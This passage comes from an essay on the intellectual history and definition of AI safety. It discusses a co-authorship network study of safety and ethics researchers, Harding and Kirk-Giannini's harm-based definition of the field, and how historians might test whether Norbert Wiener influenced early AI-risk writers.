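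A few well-connected authors lay on most of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, mainly because of the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with a great many others. The top 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of these paths, which Roytburg and Miller took as a sign that the connection between the fields was fragile. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so most of the concentration doesn't depend on which authors work in which field.

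The study covers only conference papers, so it misses the forums and company reports where AI safety researchers publish much of their work. Its data start in 2020, and it tracks co-authorship instead of citations. Two researchers who never work together may still read each other closely, and co-authorship among living researchers can't show whether any of them learned from Wiener.

### Whether AI safety covers all harms

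Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the division is a mistake. They argue that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is biased hiring or human extinction. They reject both the view that AI safety is about catastrophes from future systems and the view that it is a branch of safety engineering.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what definition of AI safety would be most useful. A good one should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and should help to reduce harm. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model, for instance, may produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in its training data, so a researcher who removes such material is working on both problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini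 conclude that companies should not have separate safety and ethics teams.

Their definition still leaves out some of AI ethics. It does not cover whether a government has the right to let a program decide asylum claims, which is a question about legitimate power even if the program harms nobody. It also leaves out what people owe to someone whom a system has already wronged.

One worry is that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it reduced harm the most, though they suspect that other work reduces harm more. Their reply assumes that funders and researchers can judge fairly well which work reduces harm the most. In practice, they tend to favour work on dangers that already have victims over work on dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, and a separate field can protect the second kind. Medicine has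 specialists in rare diseases for a similar reason. This is a good argument for some specialised teams and funds, but a weaker one for reserving the name "AI safety" for them.

Which early work counts as AI safety also depends on how the field is defined. If AI safety covers all harms, the Delphi study of 1973 and the British report of 1989 on the risks of expert systems were early examples of it, and the field is much older than Yudkowsky's institute. If it covers only catastrophes, its early literature comes from a few writers such as Wiener and Good. If it is a kind of engineering, Nancy Leveson's investigation of the Therac-25 accidents has a stronger claim to be a predecessor than the work of Wiener or Good. Even if earlier work fits one of these definitions, that does not show that later researchers read it.

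### How to tell influence from resemblance

McCarthy suggested a sensible way to settle questions about influence. He wrote that influence depends on what people read, so historians should check the references in those people's papers. He also recommended old grant proposals, funders' memoranda and referees' reports, which often record hopes that never reached print. Powell's work on the 1972 meeting shows how much these documents can reveal.

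The important evidence on whether Wiener influenced AI safety is in what Vinge, Moravec, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote between about 1988 and 2008, before the field had much money or an official history. If the first versions of their arguments about misstated goals cite Wiener or use his examples, he probably influenced them, but if his name appears only in later versions, they probably discovered his work afterwards. Missing citations would not rule out his influence, because people forget where they met an idea, and Wiener's could have reached them through a novel or a teacher.

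Shared mistakes would be better evidence of influence than shared conclusions. Manuscript scholars know that two scribes can copy a sentence correctly from different sources but are unlikely to invent the same error. If an early essay on AI risk repeated Wiener's mistaken figure for how long Samuel's program took to surpass him, the story almost certainly came from Wiener, directly or at second hand.

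The emails of the Extropians and the early posts of Yudkowsky's circle would be especially useful, because people there argued about ideas before they wrote them up. A historian could search them for the first mentions of Wiener, Good, Weizenbaum and Michie, and see whether each man's name appeared before or after arguments like his. Good died in 2009 and Vinge in 2024, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky can still say what they remember reading. The historian can compare their answers with what they wrote at the time, as Herbert Stoyan did for the programming language LISP.
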